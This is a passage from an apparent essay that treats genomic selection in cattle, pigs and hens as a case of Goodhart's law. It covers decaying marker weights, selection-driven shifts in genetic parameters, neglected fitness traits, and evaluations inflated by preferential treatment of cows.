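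Breeders often find slopes of about this size in forward validation. Too little shrinkage could explain them, and so could ageing weights. Boichard and colleagues calculated the weights without noise in the trait records, so chance overestimates cannot explain their slopes. Some of the disappointment over young bulls may therefore have come from weights that were already a generation old when breeders first used them.

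### Hens and pigs scored with old weights

Wolc and colleagues studied a closed line of brown-egg layers, one that no outside birds entered, at the breeding company Hy-Line International. They estimated weights for 23,356 markers on 16 traits, including egg weight, shell colour, egg production and body weight. The estimates used 777 birds with DNA readings, from two generations, and the records of 2,738 relatives without readings. They then used the same weights to make predictions for the birds in each of the next five generations, about 300 per generation.

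Nobody knows a hen's true breeding value, so the researchers correlated the scores with the hens' own performance and divided the result by the square root of the trait's heritability. The division corrects for the effects of chance and environment on performance, which even a perfect score could not predict. If the heritability is 0.36, a perfect score would correlate with performance at 0.6, so a correlation of 0.24 means an accuracy of 0.4.

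Average accuracy across the traits fell from 0.43 in the first generation after training to 0.33 in the second. This 23% loss is close to the 29% that kinship alone would produce. Scores based only on pedigree declined at the expected rate, and for some traits they predicted almost nothing after more than three generations.

Genomic scores stayed accurate for longer, but how much longer depended on the trait. For each trait, the researchers estimated the share of markers with no effect, which roughly indicates how many genes matter. In the fifth generation, accuracy was still 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the method, for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes, and about 0.23 for the four that seemed to depend on the most. When a trait depends on a few genes with large effects, the model can put large weights on the markers next to them, but when it depends on thousands of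 genes with small effects, the markers mostly track family relationships. The curves for single traits are noisy because they are based on only 300 birds, but the average over 16 traits is more reliable.

*Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions* later used the hen results to estimate a rate of decay. It calculated the accuracy of a separate marker component in each generation from the accuracies of the genomic and pedigree scores, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that accuracy. A straight line on that scale means the component loses the same fraction of its accuracy every generation, as D does in the decay law.

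Hollifield and colleagues studied a much larger population, 11 generations of pigs born between 2008 and 2020 at Smithfield Premium Genetics, an American breeding company. After quality checks, they had DNA readings for 53,147 pigs. They used the first four generations to predict a growth trait and a fitness trait related to litter size in each of the next five.

| | Growth trait | Fitness trait |
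|---|---|---|
| Heritability | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Records in the whole data set | 161,495 | 27,669 |
| Accuracy, first generation after training | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy, fifth generation after training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Slope, first generation after training | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Slope, fifth generation after training | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The slope relates each pig's early score to a later score calculated from all the records. At a slope of 0.21, pigs that the old weights put 10 points above average would average only about 2 points above it in the later evaluation. By the fifth generation, the fitness scores had therefore become far too spread out, and they also ranked the pigs less accurately.

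Hollifield and colleagues expected accuracy to last if there were enough data. Commercial pig lines have few ancestors, so pigs inherit DNA in long stretches, and about 5,000 independent segments account for about 98% of the genetic variation. A breeder who could estimate the effect of every segment precisely would not depend on close relatives, and the scores should stay accurate for several generations. The growth trait had enough records to come closer to this than the fitness trait did. They also cite an evaluation in Holsteins, which have a very large reference population. Squared accuracy two generations ahead was still 90% of what it was one generation ahead, which is a drop of about 5% in accuracy itself.

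Neither the pig study nor the hen study had true breeding values to check predictions against. The pig study instead compared early scores with later ones from the same kind of model. The later generations of pigs were also preselected, which lowers the measured accuracy, so the real decline may have been smaller than the measured one.

### What new records restore

Breeders can counter the decline by re-estimating the weights with records from the newest animals. When Wolc and colleagues did this for the hens, accuracy in the second generation rose from 0.33 to 0.49. About 0.10 of that gain made up for the decline from the first generation's 0.43, and the other 0.06 probably came from having more birds to learn from. The amount of data grew about fivefold between the first and fifth generations, but accuracy rose only slightly after the second. Wolc and colleagues recommend retraining in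 every generation.

*Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models* simulated a much harsher case. Without model updates, accuracy fell to about 0.2 by the second generation in almost every scheme and was close to zero by the fourth. A single update in the second generation restored it to about 0.75, roughly its starting level, but it then began to fall again.

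Recent records help most because they come from close relatives and reflect current associations between markers and traits. Hollifield and colleagues found that two or three generations of pig records gave about the same accuracy as the full history. Without the parents' generation, accuracy fell by about 0.11 for growth and 0.04 for fitness. *Effect of Genetic Architecture and Partitioning of Training Population*, a simulation study, also found that accuracy was higher when the training generations were closer to the animals being predicted. In *A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations*, Cuyabano, Wackel and colleagues (2019) tested prediction across five generations. According to *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, they concluded that breeders have to keep updating the reference population but may not need to keep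 every old genotype. Boichard and colleagues also think that dropping the oldest generations is probably worthwhile, although dropping too many leaves too little data.

Retraining works because the new records measure the trait itself. Breeders therefore have to keep weighing pigs and counting eggs, which reduces the advantage of selecting on DNA for traits that are slow or expensive to measure.

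### How much of the decline does selection cause?

Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal when the regulator's own action causes the collapse. Recombination separates markers from causal variants in wild animals too, so the decay law alone describes a proxy that becomes less accurate over generations. To show that optimization also breaks the proxy, we need evidence that accuracy falls further when breeders select on the score than when they only calculate it.

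Much of the evidence so far doesn't show that selecting on markers lowers accuracy. The simulation by Meuwissen and colleagues had no selection, and when Boichard and colleagues simulated a new generation, they drew the parents at random and still found a slope of 0.84. Hy-Line selected its hens, but it used pedigree scores until the third generation, and accuracy had already dropped from 0.43 to 0.33 by the second. Pedigree scores favour many of the same birds as genomic scores would, so the hens are not an unselected control, but Hy-Line had not yet selected them on markers.

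In Smithfield's pigs, the growth scores kept their accuracy better than the scores for the fitness trait, although Smithfield selected directly and strongly for growth in every generation and only indirectly for the fitness trait. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if selection made scores less accurate. But growth also had higher heritability and about six times as many records, which could easily hide any damage from selection.

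In 2007, Muir directly compared simulated populations of the same age, one selected on the score and the other mated at random. According to Jannink's *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (2010), accuracy declined much more rapidly when the breeder used the predictions for selection. Wolc and colleagues add that under selection, the genomic scores in Muir's simulations could become less accurate than pedigree scores. They also cite Sonesson and Meuwissen, who found that selection had little effect on accuracy when the breeder retrained the model in every generation.

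How much selection lowers accuracy depends on the trait. In simulations that kept one set of weights for ten generations, accuracy under selection fell from about 0.63 to between 0.12 and 0.16 for three of four kinds of trait. Accuracy averaged 18% higher with randomly chosen parents. If that gap also holds in the last generation, random mating would have left accuracy between about 0.14 and 0.19, so ageing would account for most of the loss. Some of the early drop is due to neither ageing nor selection, because the first candidates had trait records of their own. For the fourth kind of trait, where a few large genes caused most of the differences, selection lowered accuracy much more because it soon used up those differences. Muir's simulations also had very few genes, which may be why selection looked so harmful in them.

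Jannink's own simulation gives another way to separate the two causes. He started from the DNA of 192 barley breeding lines and simulated 20 seasons, with the breeder choosing 20 parents from 200 candidates in each cycle. In one version the breeder selected on the ordinary genomic score, and in another on a score that gave extra weight to favourable marker alleles that were still rare. Selection on the ordinary score produced fast gains at first, but they levelled off after about 12 cycles, even though the breeder kept adding new records. Selection on the weighted score lost fewer favourable alleles, produced larger gains in the long run and kept the association between markers and causal variants stronger. Both versions ran for the same number of generations, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference.

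Selection can make a marker useless even without recombination. If A is the favoured allele, the breeder may select until the marker is identical in every animal, and can then no longer use it to identify those that still lack B. Retraining won't help, because no weight can make a marker informative when it doesn't vary. It also cannot bring back a favourable allele that the population has lost.

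The breeder's choice of generation interval also affects how quickly the proxy decays. The association weakens with each generation, and genomic selection shortens the time between generations. If the recombination rate is c = 0.1 per generation, a herd with a six-year interval keeps 81% of the association after twelve years, or two generations. A herd with a three-year interval goes through four generations in that time and keeps 66%.

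If the weights lose accuracy only because generations pass, the breeder can retrain after a fixed number of generations, however strict the selection. If selection itself makes the score less accurate, stricter selection means retraining sooner, and possibly changing the score to protect rare alleles. The same question arises with probes on a model's internals, which can lose accuracy even when the model isn't trained on their output.

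### Editing a marker that is not the cause

Selection on a marker brings along the DNA around it, which may include the causal variant. A breeder who edited the genome could change only the marker. The calf in the three-marker example had a score of 7 kg and no copies of the third marker's allele, which had a weight of +2 kg per copy. Editing in two copies would raise its score to 11 kg. If the marker is not itself a cause of milk yield, the calf's daughters would give no more milk than they would have without the edit.

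Editing a marker that doesn't itself affect milk yield is the clearest example of the causal failure. Ordinary breeding might preserve the association between the marker and a nearby causal variant for centuries, but editing the marker alone breaks it immediately in the edited animals, without any recombination. If the breeder edited many calves and added their daughters' records to the reference population, the marker's weight would shrink toward zero, because the daughters of edited bulls would give no extra milk. By then, a breeder who hadn't checked whether the marker affected yield before editing would have paid for a generation of useless changes.

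Gene editing requires knowing the causal variants, and a genomic score can identify them only if they are among the positions it uses. When Boichard and colleagues included the simulated causal variants in the model, those variants accounted for about 96% of the contributions to the score, and nearby markers had almost no weight. Standard chips contain few causal variants, however, and knowing only a small part of them does not slow the loss of accuracy. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* trained several models on five simulated generations and predicted the next five. When the known variants explained 5% of the genetic variance, every model lost accuracy at a similar rate. When they explained 80%, a model that treated the causal variants as a separate group lost accuracy more slowly. The standard genomic model and two machine-learning methods, which did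 not treat them separately, lost accuracy about as fast as they had at 5%.

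## Pig lines in which selection changed the genetics behind the score

Even if a breeder knew every causal variant, could genotype all of them directly and had estimated each one's effect without error, the score's weights would still go out of date under selection. Recombination could not make the score less accurate, because it would not rely on markers. But an allele's effect depends on its own frequency and on the frequencies of the alleles it interacts with, and selection changes both.

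This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The breeder estimates weights in one population and keeps using them after selection has made the population quite different. The clearest evidence from a commercial population comes from a pig line in which the heritability of growth halved within a decade.

### An allele's effect depends on its frequency

A single causal variant with alleles B and b gives an animal a trait value of +a if it has two copies of B, −a if it has two copies of b, and d if it has one of each. If d is zero, each copy of B adds the same amount. If d is not zero, the first copy adds more or less than the second, which geneticists call dominance.

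The breeder wants to know how much the trait changes, on average, when a B replaces a b. Let p be the frequency of B in the population and q = 1 − p the frequency of b. If animals mate at random, the animal's other allele is B with probability p, and the replacement changes its value from d to a. With probability q the other allele is b, and the value changes from −a to d. The average effect is therefore

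α = p(a − d) + q(a + d) = a + d(q − p)

With a = 1 and d = 0.5, α is 1 when B has a frequency of 0.5. Once selection has raised the frequency to 0.9, α is 0.6, so the old weight overstates the value of each extra copy by two-thirds. The variant also contributes less to the differences between animals, as the genetic variance it contributes, 2pqα², falls from 0.50 to 0.065. Most of this drop would happen without dominance, because few b alleles are left to replace. With d = 0, the variance would still fall to 0.18.

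A d of 0.5 is fairly high. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2022) simulated livestock with an average d of 0.2 times the size of a and a standard deviation of 0.3, which gave a pattern like the one observed in pigs. With a d of 0.2, α would fall only from 1 to 0.84. But a few variants in such a population have a d larger than a. With a d of 1.5, α would fall from 1 to −0.2, and selection using the old weight would favour the wrong allele.

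Genes also interact, which is called epistasis. Suppose a copy of B adds 1.5 to a trait in animals with two copies of an allele C at another position, and 0.5 in animals with none. Leaving dominance aside, selection that raised the frequency of C from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the right weight for B from 0.6 to 1.4, even if B's own frequency did not change. Nobody knows how many such interactions there are in livestock. Wientjes and colleagues took their network of interactions from yeast, where about 90% of the genes associated with a trait interact with at least one other.

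New records repair most of this damage because they measure each allele's effect at its current frequency, unless the population has lost or fixed the allele. Selection can also increase the variance for a while if the population has many rare favourable alleles. *Increasing Long-Term Response by Selecting for Favorable Minor Alleles* points out that a favourable allele adds more variance as it rises from rarity to a frequency of 0.5, and less after that.

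### The Bulmer effect

The Bulmer effect, which Michael Bulmer described in 1971, also lowers accuracy after only one generation of selection, long before allele frequencies have changed much.

We can calculate its size for the breeder in the earlier example, who keeps the top 5% of candidates using scores with an accuracy of 0.7. True merit has a standard deviation of 100 points, so its variance is 10,000. If the model has shrunk the scores correctly, they account for 4,900 of this variance and leave 5,100 unexplained.

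Selection removes most of the differences in score. According to *Response to genomic selection*, the scores of the chosen animals keep a fraction 1 − k of their original variance, where

k = i(i − x)

and x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the average. For the top 5%, i is 2.06, x is 1.64 and k is about 0.86, which is within the usual range of 0.7 to 0.9. The variance of the scores falls from 4,900 to about 680. The 5,100 stays as it was, because the breeder could not select on something the scores missed. Among the chosen animals, the accuracy is therefore

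√(680 / 5,780) ≈ 0.34

Regressional Goodhart is a reasonable name for this in the chosen animals themselves. The slope of true merit on score is still 1 among them, and the correlation is lower only because their scores fall in a narrow range, where errors matter more.

The argument for calling this extremal Goodhart is stronger in the next generation. The chosen parents all have high scores, but because of different alleles. A parent that lacks a good allele at one position usually has good ones elsewhere, or it would not have been chosen. Good alleles at different positions therefore become negatively associated, and the offspring differ less in merit than their grandparents' generation did.

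Before selection, the variance among offspring came equally from differences between their parents and from the way each parent's chromosomes are shuffled when it makes eggs or sperm. Each source contributed 5,000. The parental part has now fallen to 2,890 while the shuffled part is unchanged, so the standard deviation of true merit is 89 points instead of 100. If the scores predict the shuffled part as well as they did before, their accuracy among the new candidates is about 0.59. Keeping the top 5% again would then bring a gain of about 109 points, compared with 144 in the first round. A breeder who used the old accuracy and standard deviation in the breeder's equation would overestimate the gain by about a third.

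Hidalgo Moreno (2021) explains in *Changes in genetic parameters and accuracy of genomic selection* that this loss of variance levels off because recombination roughly halves the negative association in every generation while selection creates more of it. Over longer periods, changes in allele frequency matter more.

### Ten years of records from one pig line

Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, looked for such changes in one line at Smithfield Premium Genetics, whose pigs Hollifield and colleagues also studied. The records ran from 2009 to 2018 and covered two growth traits, measured in about 150,000 pigs, and three fitness traits with 21,000 to 23,000 records each. One fitness trait was for prolificacy and two were for litter survival. The company wanted to lower one of the survival traits and increase the other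 four traits.

The researchers divided the records into overlapping three-year windows, with a final window of four years, and estimated the heritabilities and genetic correlations separately in each. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genes affect two traits. At −1, every animal with better genes for growth would have correspondingly worse genes for litter size. The researchers ran every analysis twice, once with the DNA readings and once with only the pedigree and trait records.

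| | With DNA, 2009–2011 | With DNA, 2015–2018 | Pedigree only, 2009–2011 | Pedigree only, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritability of growth (first trait) | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Heritability of prolificacy | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Heritability of litter survival (first trait) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Genetic correlation, growth and prolificacy | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
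| Genetic correlation, growth and litter survival | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.65 |

The second growth trait changed almost exactly as the first did. The survival trait that the company wanted to lower had a weak positive correlation with growth, and that correlation hardly changed.

The evaluation uses these numbers to score the animals. A breeder may update the scores every week but still use a heritability estimated years ago, because re-estimating it with large amounts of DNA data takes a lot of computing. If a pig grew 100 grams a day faster than its group and the breeder has no other information about it, a model that assumes a heritability of 0.35 predicts that 35 grams of the advantage are genetic. If the heritability has fallen to 0.165, the right figure is about 17 grams, so the model predicts about twice the genetic advantage it should for every such pig.

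Outdated correlations lead the breeder to underestimate side effects. If the breeder selects only for growth and improves it by one genetic standard deviation, a correlation of −0.31 implies that prolificacy falls by 0.31 of its own standard deviation. At −0.58, it falls by 0.58, so a breeder still using −0.31 would expect about half of the actual decline.

### What might have caused the change

Hidalgo and colleagues attribute the falling heritabilities and worsening correlations to strong selection, which is plausible. It is harder to show that genomic selection in particular was responsible, because there was no unselected line for comparison and the company had been selecting for growth all along. Judging by the speed of genetic progress, genomic selection effectively started around 2014, and the number of pigs with DNA readings rose from about 2,000 that year to 8,500 the next. But the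 heritability of one survival trait fell mostly in the first three windows, before genomic selection could have had much effect.

Heritability is also a ratio, so it can fall without any loss of genetic variation. In these pigs the genetic variance of growth declined, but the unexplained variance also rose. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that it rose partly because larger pigs differ more from one another in absolute terms. The genetic correlation between two traits is their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, divided by the product of their genetic standard deviations. In the analysis with DNA, the covariances between growth and fitness stayed roughly stable, and the correlations became more negative mainly because the variances shrank. If the genetic variance of growth halved and nothing else changed, a correlation of −0.31 would become −0.44.

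The change can still do harm. When a breeder selects on growth alone, the genetic loss in fitness per unit of growth gained equals the covariance between the two traits divided by the genetic variance of growth. If the covariance is stable and the variance halves, the fitness lost per unit of growth doubles.

Theory predicts this kind of change whenever breeders select for several traits at once. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites Douglas Falconer's 1960 argument that alleles good for both traits spread first and reach fixation, so the remaining variation comes increasingly from alleles that help one trait and harm the other. Itoh later showed mathematically that selection on several traits always shifts the genetic correlation in the undesirable direction.

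*Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* describes the changes before genomic selection as slow and the later ones as rapid. But Hidalgo and colleagues cite a study of Australian Holsteins in which the genetic correlation between survival and milk yield fell from 0.45 in 1993–1994 to −0.15 in 2009–2010, almost entirely before genomic scores were in use. Changes in farm management may explain part of that shift, which is another reason to be cautious about the pig results. *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* lists other possible causes, including random drift in allele frequencies and changes in how a company defines a trait.

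Evidence from other species is mixed. In slides titled *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Ignacy Misztal and Daniela Lourenco of the University of Georgia, who also worked on the pig study, report that the heritability of growth in a broiler line fell from 0.30 to 0.14, a figure the company found to be correct. In American Holsteins, with a million genotyped animals, the heritability of milk yield fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. Holsteins have been under genomic selection for longer than most populations, so the method does not always cause a large drop.

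Progress did not slow in Smithfield's pigs either. Hidalgo and colleagues think that accuracy rose as more pigs were genotyped, and that this made up for the lost genetic variance. In the breeder's equation, a rise in accuracy (r) can offset a fall in the genetic standard deviation (σ), but r cannot exceed 1.

### Traits that the score leaves out

Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, start from what they call unofficial reports that secondary traits are getting worse more often than before. Their slides list poorer sow survival in pigs, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, short teats and more calf deaths in dairy herds, and less resistance to heat and disease. These are informal industry reports without published figures, so they are better evidence of what breeders worry about than of how large the problem is.

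In their explanation, commercial breeders first selected for production, and fertility and survival declined because some genes that raise production also harm fitness. Farmers compensated with better housing, feeding and veterinary care. When that was no longer enough, breeders added the declining traits to their selection index, a weighted sum of the scores for several traits. Genomic selection then sped up genetic change, especially in traits with high heritability and many records, such as growth. Farm management did not improve any faster, so a decline in fitness that better care used to hide can become visible on the farm.

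Misztal and Lourenco also cite resource allocation theory. An animal has limited energy, and what it uses for growth or milk is not available for fighting disease or raising offspring. The harder breeders select for production, the stronger this trade-off should become. The theory would explain why the correlations in the pigs became more negative, but so would Falconer's argument, and the pig data cannot distinguish between them.

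If a score leaves out survival, and growth and survival have a constant negative correlation, survival declines from the first round of selection in proportion to the gain in growth. Such a score is a badly chosen goal and would do harm at any level of selection. The failure becomes extremal when the correlation worsens as selection continues, or when a decline that farmers could tolerate at first becomes too large to manage.

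### Adding the missing traits to the index

Breeders reply that there is a well-known remedy, which is to record the declining trait, estimate breeding values for it and add it to the index. Dekkers and van der Werf set out the theory in *Breeding Goals and Phenotyping Programs for Multi-Trait Improvement in the Genomics Era*. The breeder gives each trait an economic value, the profit from one more unit of it. If the model estimates all the breeding values jointly, the best index is the sum of the breeding values, each multiplied by its economic value.

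Adding survival to the breeding goal may not change which pigs the breeder chooses if nobody records survival. Suppose growth and survival are equally valuable per genetic standard deviation and have a genetic correlation of −0.5. With records on growth alone, the model gives every pig a survival score of −0.5 times its growth score. The index, which adds the two scores, is then half the growth score, so it ranks the pigs exactly as growth does.

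The next table shows the response for each unit of selection intensity, in genetic standard deviations, as the records on survival improve.

| Accuracy of survival from its own records | Change in growth | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|
| No records | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| 0.3 | +0.69 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | +0.48 | +0.09 |

Survival stops declining only when its own records give an accuracy of about 0.53. The combined value of the two traits rises in every row, so the breeder gains from better records even though growth improves more slowly. Dekkers and van der Werf reach the same qualitative conclusion, that a trait with high economic value can still get worse if it is hard to measure and opposed to one that is easy to measure.

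Genomic selection has worked well in dairy cattle, where fertility and lifespan records are plentiful. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that progress sped up most in those traits. Misztal and Lourenco agree that genomic selection can improve fitness traits that breeders record widely, but they expect more trouble in pigs and chickens. Their slides put the ratio of fertility records to performance records at roughly 1 to 1 in cattle, 1 to 15 in pigs and 1 to 200 in laying hens. In an example of a pig population with 1,000 sows per generation, growth improved by 0.65 phenotypic standard deviations a generation, while the number of piglets born dead improved by only 0.02. Part of that gap comes from the low heritability of stillbirth, which more records would not change.

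Dekkers and van der Werf also point out that errors in the economic values do more harm when scores are more accurate, because selection then changes the animals more in the wrong direction. The same applies to proxies in general. They cite a study of dairy cattle by Amer, who calculated that genomic selection could make the balance between robustness and production worse than the older method of testing bulls on their daughters did. This happened when the reference population was small and there were fewer records on robustness than on production.

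Breeders also have to notice that a trait is declining before they can add it to the score. Misztal and Lourenco warn that the decline may be slow and hard to see, yet hard to reverse. They recommend recalculating the genetic parameters every generation and, where a trait is hard to record, selecting on broad measures such as survival or length of productive life. Broad measures are likely to pick up problems that nobody thought to look for.

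### Rare alleles over fifty generations

No commercial population has been under genomic selection long enough to show its long-run effects, so the evidence for them comes from simulations. In Jannink's barley simulation, gains from the ordinary score levelled off mainly because favourable alleles disappeared and the population ran out of genetic variance. A rare allele appears in few plants with records, so the model estimates its effect poorly and shrinks its weight toward zero. The allele can then vanish by chance or because it sits on the same stretch of DNA as an unfavourable one.

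Wientjes and colleagues simulated 50 generations of livestock. Each generation had 1,000 candidates, and the best 100 males and 100 females became parents. The trait started with 2,000 causal variants. The breeder selected on the animals' own performance, on pedigree scores or on genomic scores. The scores were re-estimated every generation with records from the previous three, so stale weights were not the main problem.

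Genomic selection gave the fastest short-term progress under every genetic model. After 50 generations it was still ahead of pedigree selection, but where genes interacted, selection on the animals' own performance had overtaken both. Genomic and pedigree selection lost similar amounts of genetic variance, much more than selection on performance did. When genes interacted, allele frequencies changed less but the alleles' effects changed substantially, consistent with the formula for B and C.

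A companion paper by Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2023) tracked individual variants. About five times as many unfavourable alleles reached fixation under genomic and pedigree selection as under selection on performance. Under pedigree selection, this was mainly due to drift, because the method tends to choose whole families and so narrows the population. Under genomic selection, more of the unfavourable alleles spread because they were close to a favourable allele that the breeder was selecting.

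Jannink's weighted score, which did better in the long run, divided each marker's weight by the square root of the favourable allele's frequency. An allele at 4% therefore counted five times as much as its estimate alone would give it, and one at 64% only 1.25 times as much. The weighting hardly reduced the early gain. *Upweighting rare favourable alleles increases long-term genetic gain in genomic selection programs* starts with even stronger weights and evens them out toward the end of the planned programme. That produced up to 30.8% more long-term gain than the ordinary score and up to 8% more than Jannink's weights, but slowed early progress somewhat.

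*Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, a more recent simulation study, found much smaller benefits. The best weighting raised genetic gain after 50 generations by only 1.6%, although inbreeding was 16% lower. Gain was up to 1.2% lower in the early generations and took 25 generations to catch up, which is about 75 years in dairy cattle, at about three years per generation. Jannink's simulation may have overstated the benefit because he gave rare causal variants larger effects than common ones, so losing them reduced gain more.

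Wientjes also studied two real pig populations and concluded, according to Wageningen University & Research, that selecting on many traits spreads the pressure across the genome and limits the loss of variation. Breeders who add survival and fertility to the index to stop those traits from declining may therefore also slow the loss of rare alleles without a special weighting, though each added trait slows progress in growth.

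## Owners who inflate the records, and alleles that score well and do harm

The breeding scores described so far became less reliable through chance, recombination and shifting allele frequencies, without anyone working against the breeder. But an owner can profit from an animal's high score whether or not the score is accurate. Good feeding won't change an animal's DNA, but it will raise a cow's recorded milk yield, and breeders estimate marker weights from such records.

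### How better care gets into the marker weights

National evaluations correct each cow's yield for her herd, year and season, so that good management does not look like good genes. The correction assumes that cows in the same herd get much the same care. Geneticists use the term preferential treatment for management, such as better housing or feed, that changes the yield of some cows but not of most of their herd mates. The evaluation model has no data on this treatment, so it attributes part of the extra milk to the cow's genes.

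Meinert and Norman (1998), in *Merit of Outliers for Milk Yield as Indicators of Accuracy*, note that cows of outstanding merit are worth a lot of money and that their owners often keep giving them special attention. The owners may not be trying to deceive anyone, since this attention makes sense on the farm and causes trouble only in the evaluation. The Canadian Dairy Network likewise notes that calves from sought-after young bulls generally get very good care because they are a large investment.

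If extra care adds 1,000 kg to a cow's yield, a model with a heritability of 0.3 and no other information about her attributes 300 kg of that to her genes. It then predicts that she will pass on half, or 150 kg, to her calves. *Potential Biases in Predicted Transmitting Abilities of Females from Preferential Treatment* (Kuhn, Boettcher and Freeman, 1994) simulated ten patterns of special care under the American evaluation model. The bias in the merit a cow was predicted to pass on grew in proportion to the treatment, and ranged from 6% to 39% of the treatment's effect. Treating her relatives as well increased the bias more than treating her in more lactations did, presumably because the model also uses relatives' records to estimate her merit.

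Preferential treatment of cows also biases the evaluations of their sires. *Biases in Predicted Transmitting Abilities of Sires When Daughters Receive Preferential Treatment* (Kuhn and Freeman, 1995) reports simulations in which this bias was 10% to 77% of the treatment effect when the daughters were spread over many herds. It was at most 18% when the treated daughters were all in one herd, probably because the model attributes much of their shared advantage to the herd. A single owner can therefore inflate a bull's evaluation less than many owners who all give his daughters preferential treatment.

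Genomic selection also carries the bias to animals that never received special care. Suppose a marker allele has no effect on milk but is more common in elite families. Ten percent of cows without the allele and 20% of cows with one copy get special care that adds 500 kg of milk. Cows with one copy then give 50 kg more on average, so the model will tend to give the allele a positive weight. Every calf that carries it will score higher, including calves on farms that treat all their cows alike.

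### Elite cows and ordinary cows in France

Dassonneville, Baur and colleagues (2012), in *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias*, looked for this inflation in three French breeds. Their data covered 11,884 elite females, which breeding companies had paid to genotype, and 7,032 cows that a research project had chosen to represent ordinary herds. They calculated every cow's genomic score twice, once using only bulls' records, which average over many daughters, and once adding the genotyped cows' own records.

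The researchers ran the comparison for milk yield and for somatic cell count, a measure of udder health that owners are very unlikely to inflate through special care. The table shows how much the average score rose, in genetic standard deviations, when they added the cows' own records.

| Breed | Milk, elite cows | Milk, ordinary cows | Cell count, elite cows | Cell count, ordinary cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
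| Montbéliarde | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Normande | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Holstein | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the records were unbiased, the changes in the cows' scores should average about zero. In the Normande breed, the elite cows' scores rose by about 240 kg of milk, about 170 kg more than the ordinary cows' scores. The gap between elite and ordinary cows was about 100 kg in the Montbéliarde and 80 kg in the Holstein.

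Cell count is an imperfect control. Its heritability is 0.15, against 0.3 for milk yield, so a cow's own record changes her cell-count score less. But this difference would only roughly halve the gap between elite and ordinary cows, and for cell count the gap almost disappeared. Dassonneville and colleagues call preferential treatment the most immediate explanation, though they could not rule out that the calculation without own records had underestimated the elite cows. The result also applies only to the group as a whole, and the scores of many elite cows fell when the researchers added their records.

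The inflated records also affected the model's marker weights. Dassonneville and colleagues report that in American data, the marker effects on the X chromosome suggested a systematic difference between females and males. Cows have two X chromosomes and bulls have one, so a model can use markers there to tell the sexes apart. The model had apparently learned to associate being a cow with high merit, because the cows in the reference population had inflated evaluations.

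Long before genomic selection, some bulls' evaluations showed signs that their daughters had received special care. Meinert and Norman studied 217 Holstein bulls that artificial insemination companies took on after the bulls had their first daughters outside the companies' testing programmes. For 150 of them, the evaluation fell after a second group of daughters came into milk. Companies choose bulls with high first evaluations, so some decline is normal, but an earlier study had found a smaller decline in bulls that the companies had tested themselves. The first daughters of some bulls from outside the programmes appear to have received special care while the companies were deciding whether to buy the bulls.

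### Excluding the records or discounting them

The simplest defence is to leave cows out of the reference population, as Canada and a European consortium did at first, but this wastes a lot of data. *Including cow information in genomic prediction of Holstein dairy cattle* (Cooper, Wiggans and VanRaden, 2014) reports that females supplied 74% of the DNA readings that the American system received in 2013. Most of these animals probably get no special care, and breeders will need their records if fewer bulls have large groups of daughters.

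The United States kept the cows and corrected their evaluations from April 2010. Cassell and Wiggans (2011) reported in *Adjustments make all cow PTAs similar to those on genomically tested cows* that evaluations of highly selected cows had not made genomic predictions more accurate. For Holstein milk yield, the evaluators subtracted about 356 kg from each cow's deviation from her parents' average and multiplied the rest by 0.84, which gave cows about the same average and spread as bulls. A cow with a deviation of 1,000 kg kept about 541 kg of it.

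The evaluators tested the correction by predicting Holstein bulls' 2010 evaluations from 2006 data. Reliability, roughly the squared accuracy, averaged 66.5% across milk, fat and protein when the reference population contained only bulls. Adding about 2,450 cows with uncorrected evaluations lowered it to 63.5%, while adding the same cows with corrected evaluations raised it to 67.1%.

In April 2011 the evaluators extended the adjustment to cows that had not been genotyped. The trade magazine Hoard's Dairyman reported that evaluations of genotyped Holsteins would then lose a further 221 pounds of milk (about 100 kg) before they entered the genomic predictions. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also subtracted 420 or 701 pounds from the evaluations of genotyped Holstein cows from abroad, depending on how reliable the evaluation was.

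As Dassonneville and colleagues note, a uniform discount treats a pampered cow the same as one that inherited unusually good genes, so it also penalizes owners who treat all their cows alike. It also leaves most of the incentive to give a favourite cow better care. Under the 2010 formula, an extra kilogram of deviation still added 0.84 kg.

The Canadian Dairy Network looked for signs of special care instead, and found that the best indicator for a bull was the share of his daughters born by embryo transfer, in which another cow carries a valuable cow's embryo. From April 2014 it reduced a bull's evaluation by 5.5 kg of milk for each percentage point above 30%, so a bull with 50% would lose 110 kg. The largest total penalty was 359 points on the national profit index. That August it also adjusted the evaluations of cows that were far out of line with their pedigrees, which lowered some of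 the top Holsteins by 200 to 450 points.

Genomic scores can also reveal inflation passed down a family. The Canadian Dairy Network found that 525 heifers genotyped early by their breeders, mostly from elite families, had genomic scores averaging 205 index points below their parent averages. Special care can inflate a mother's record, and therefore her daughter's parent average, but it doesn't change the daughter's markers. This check works only if the marker weights come from clean records, which Canada tried to ensure by leaving cows out of the data used to estimate them.

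### False entries in the Dutch cattle register

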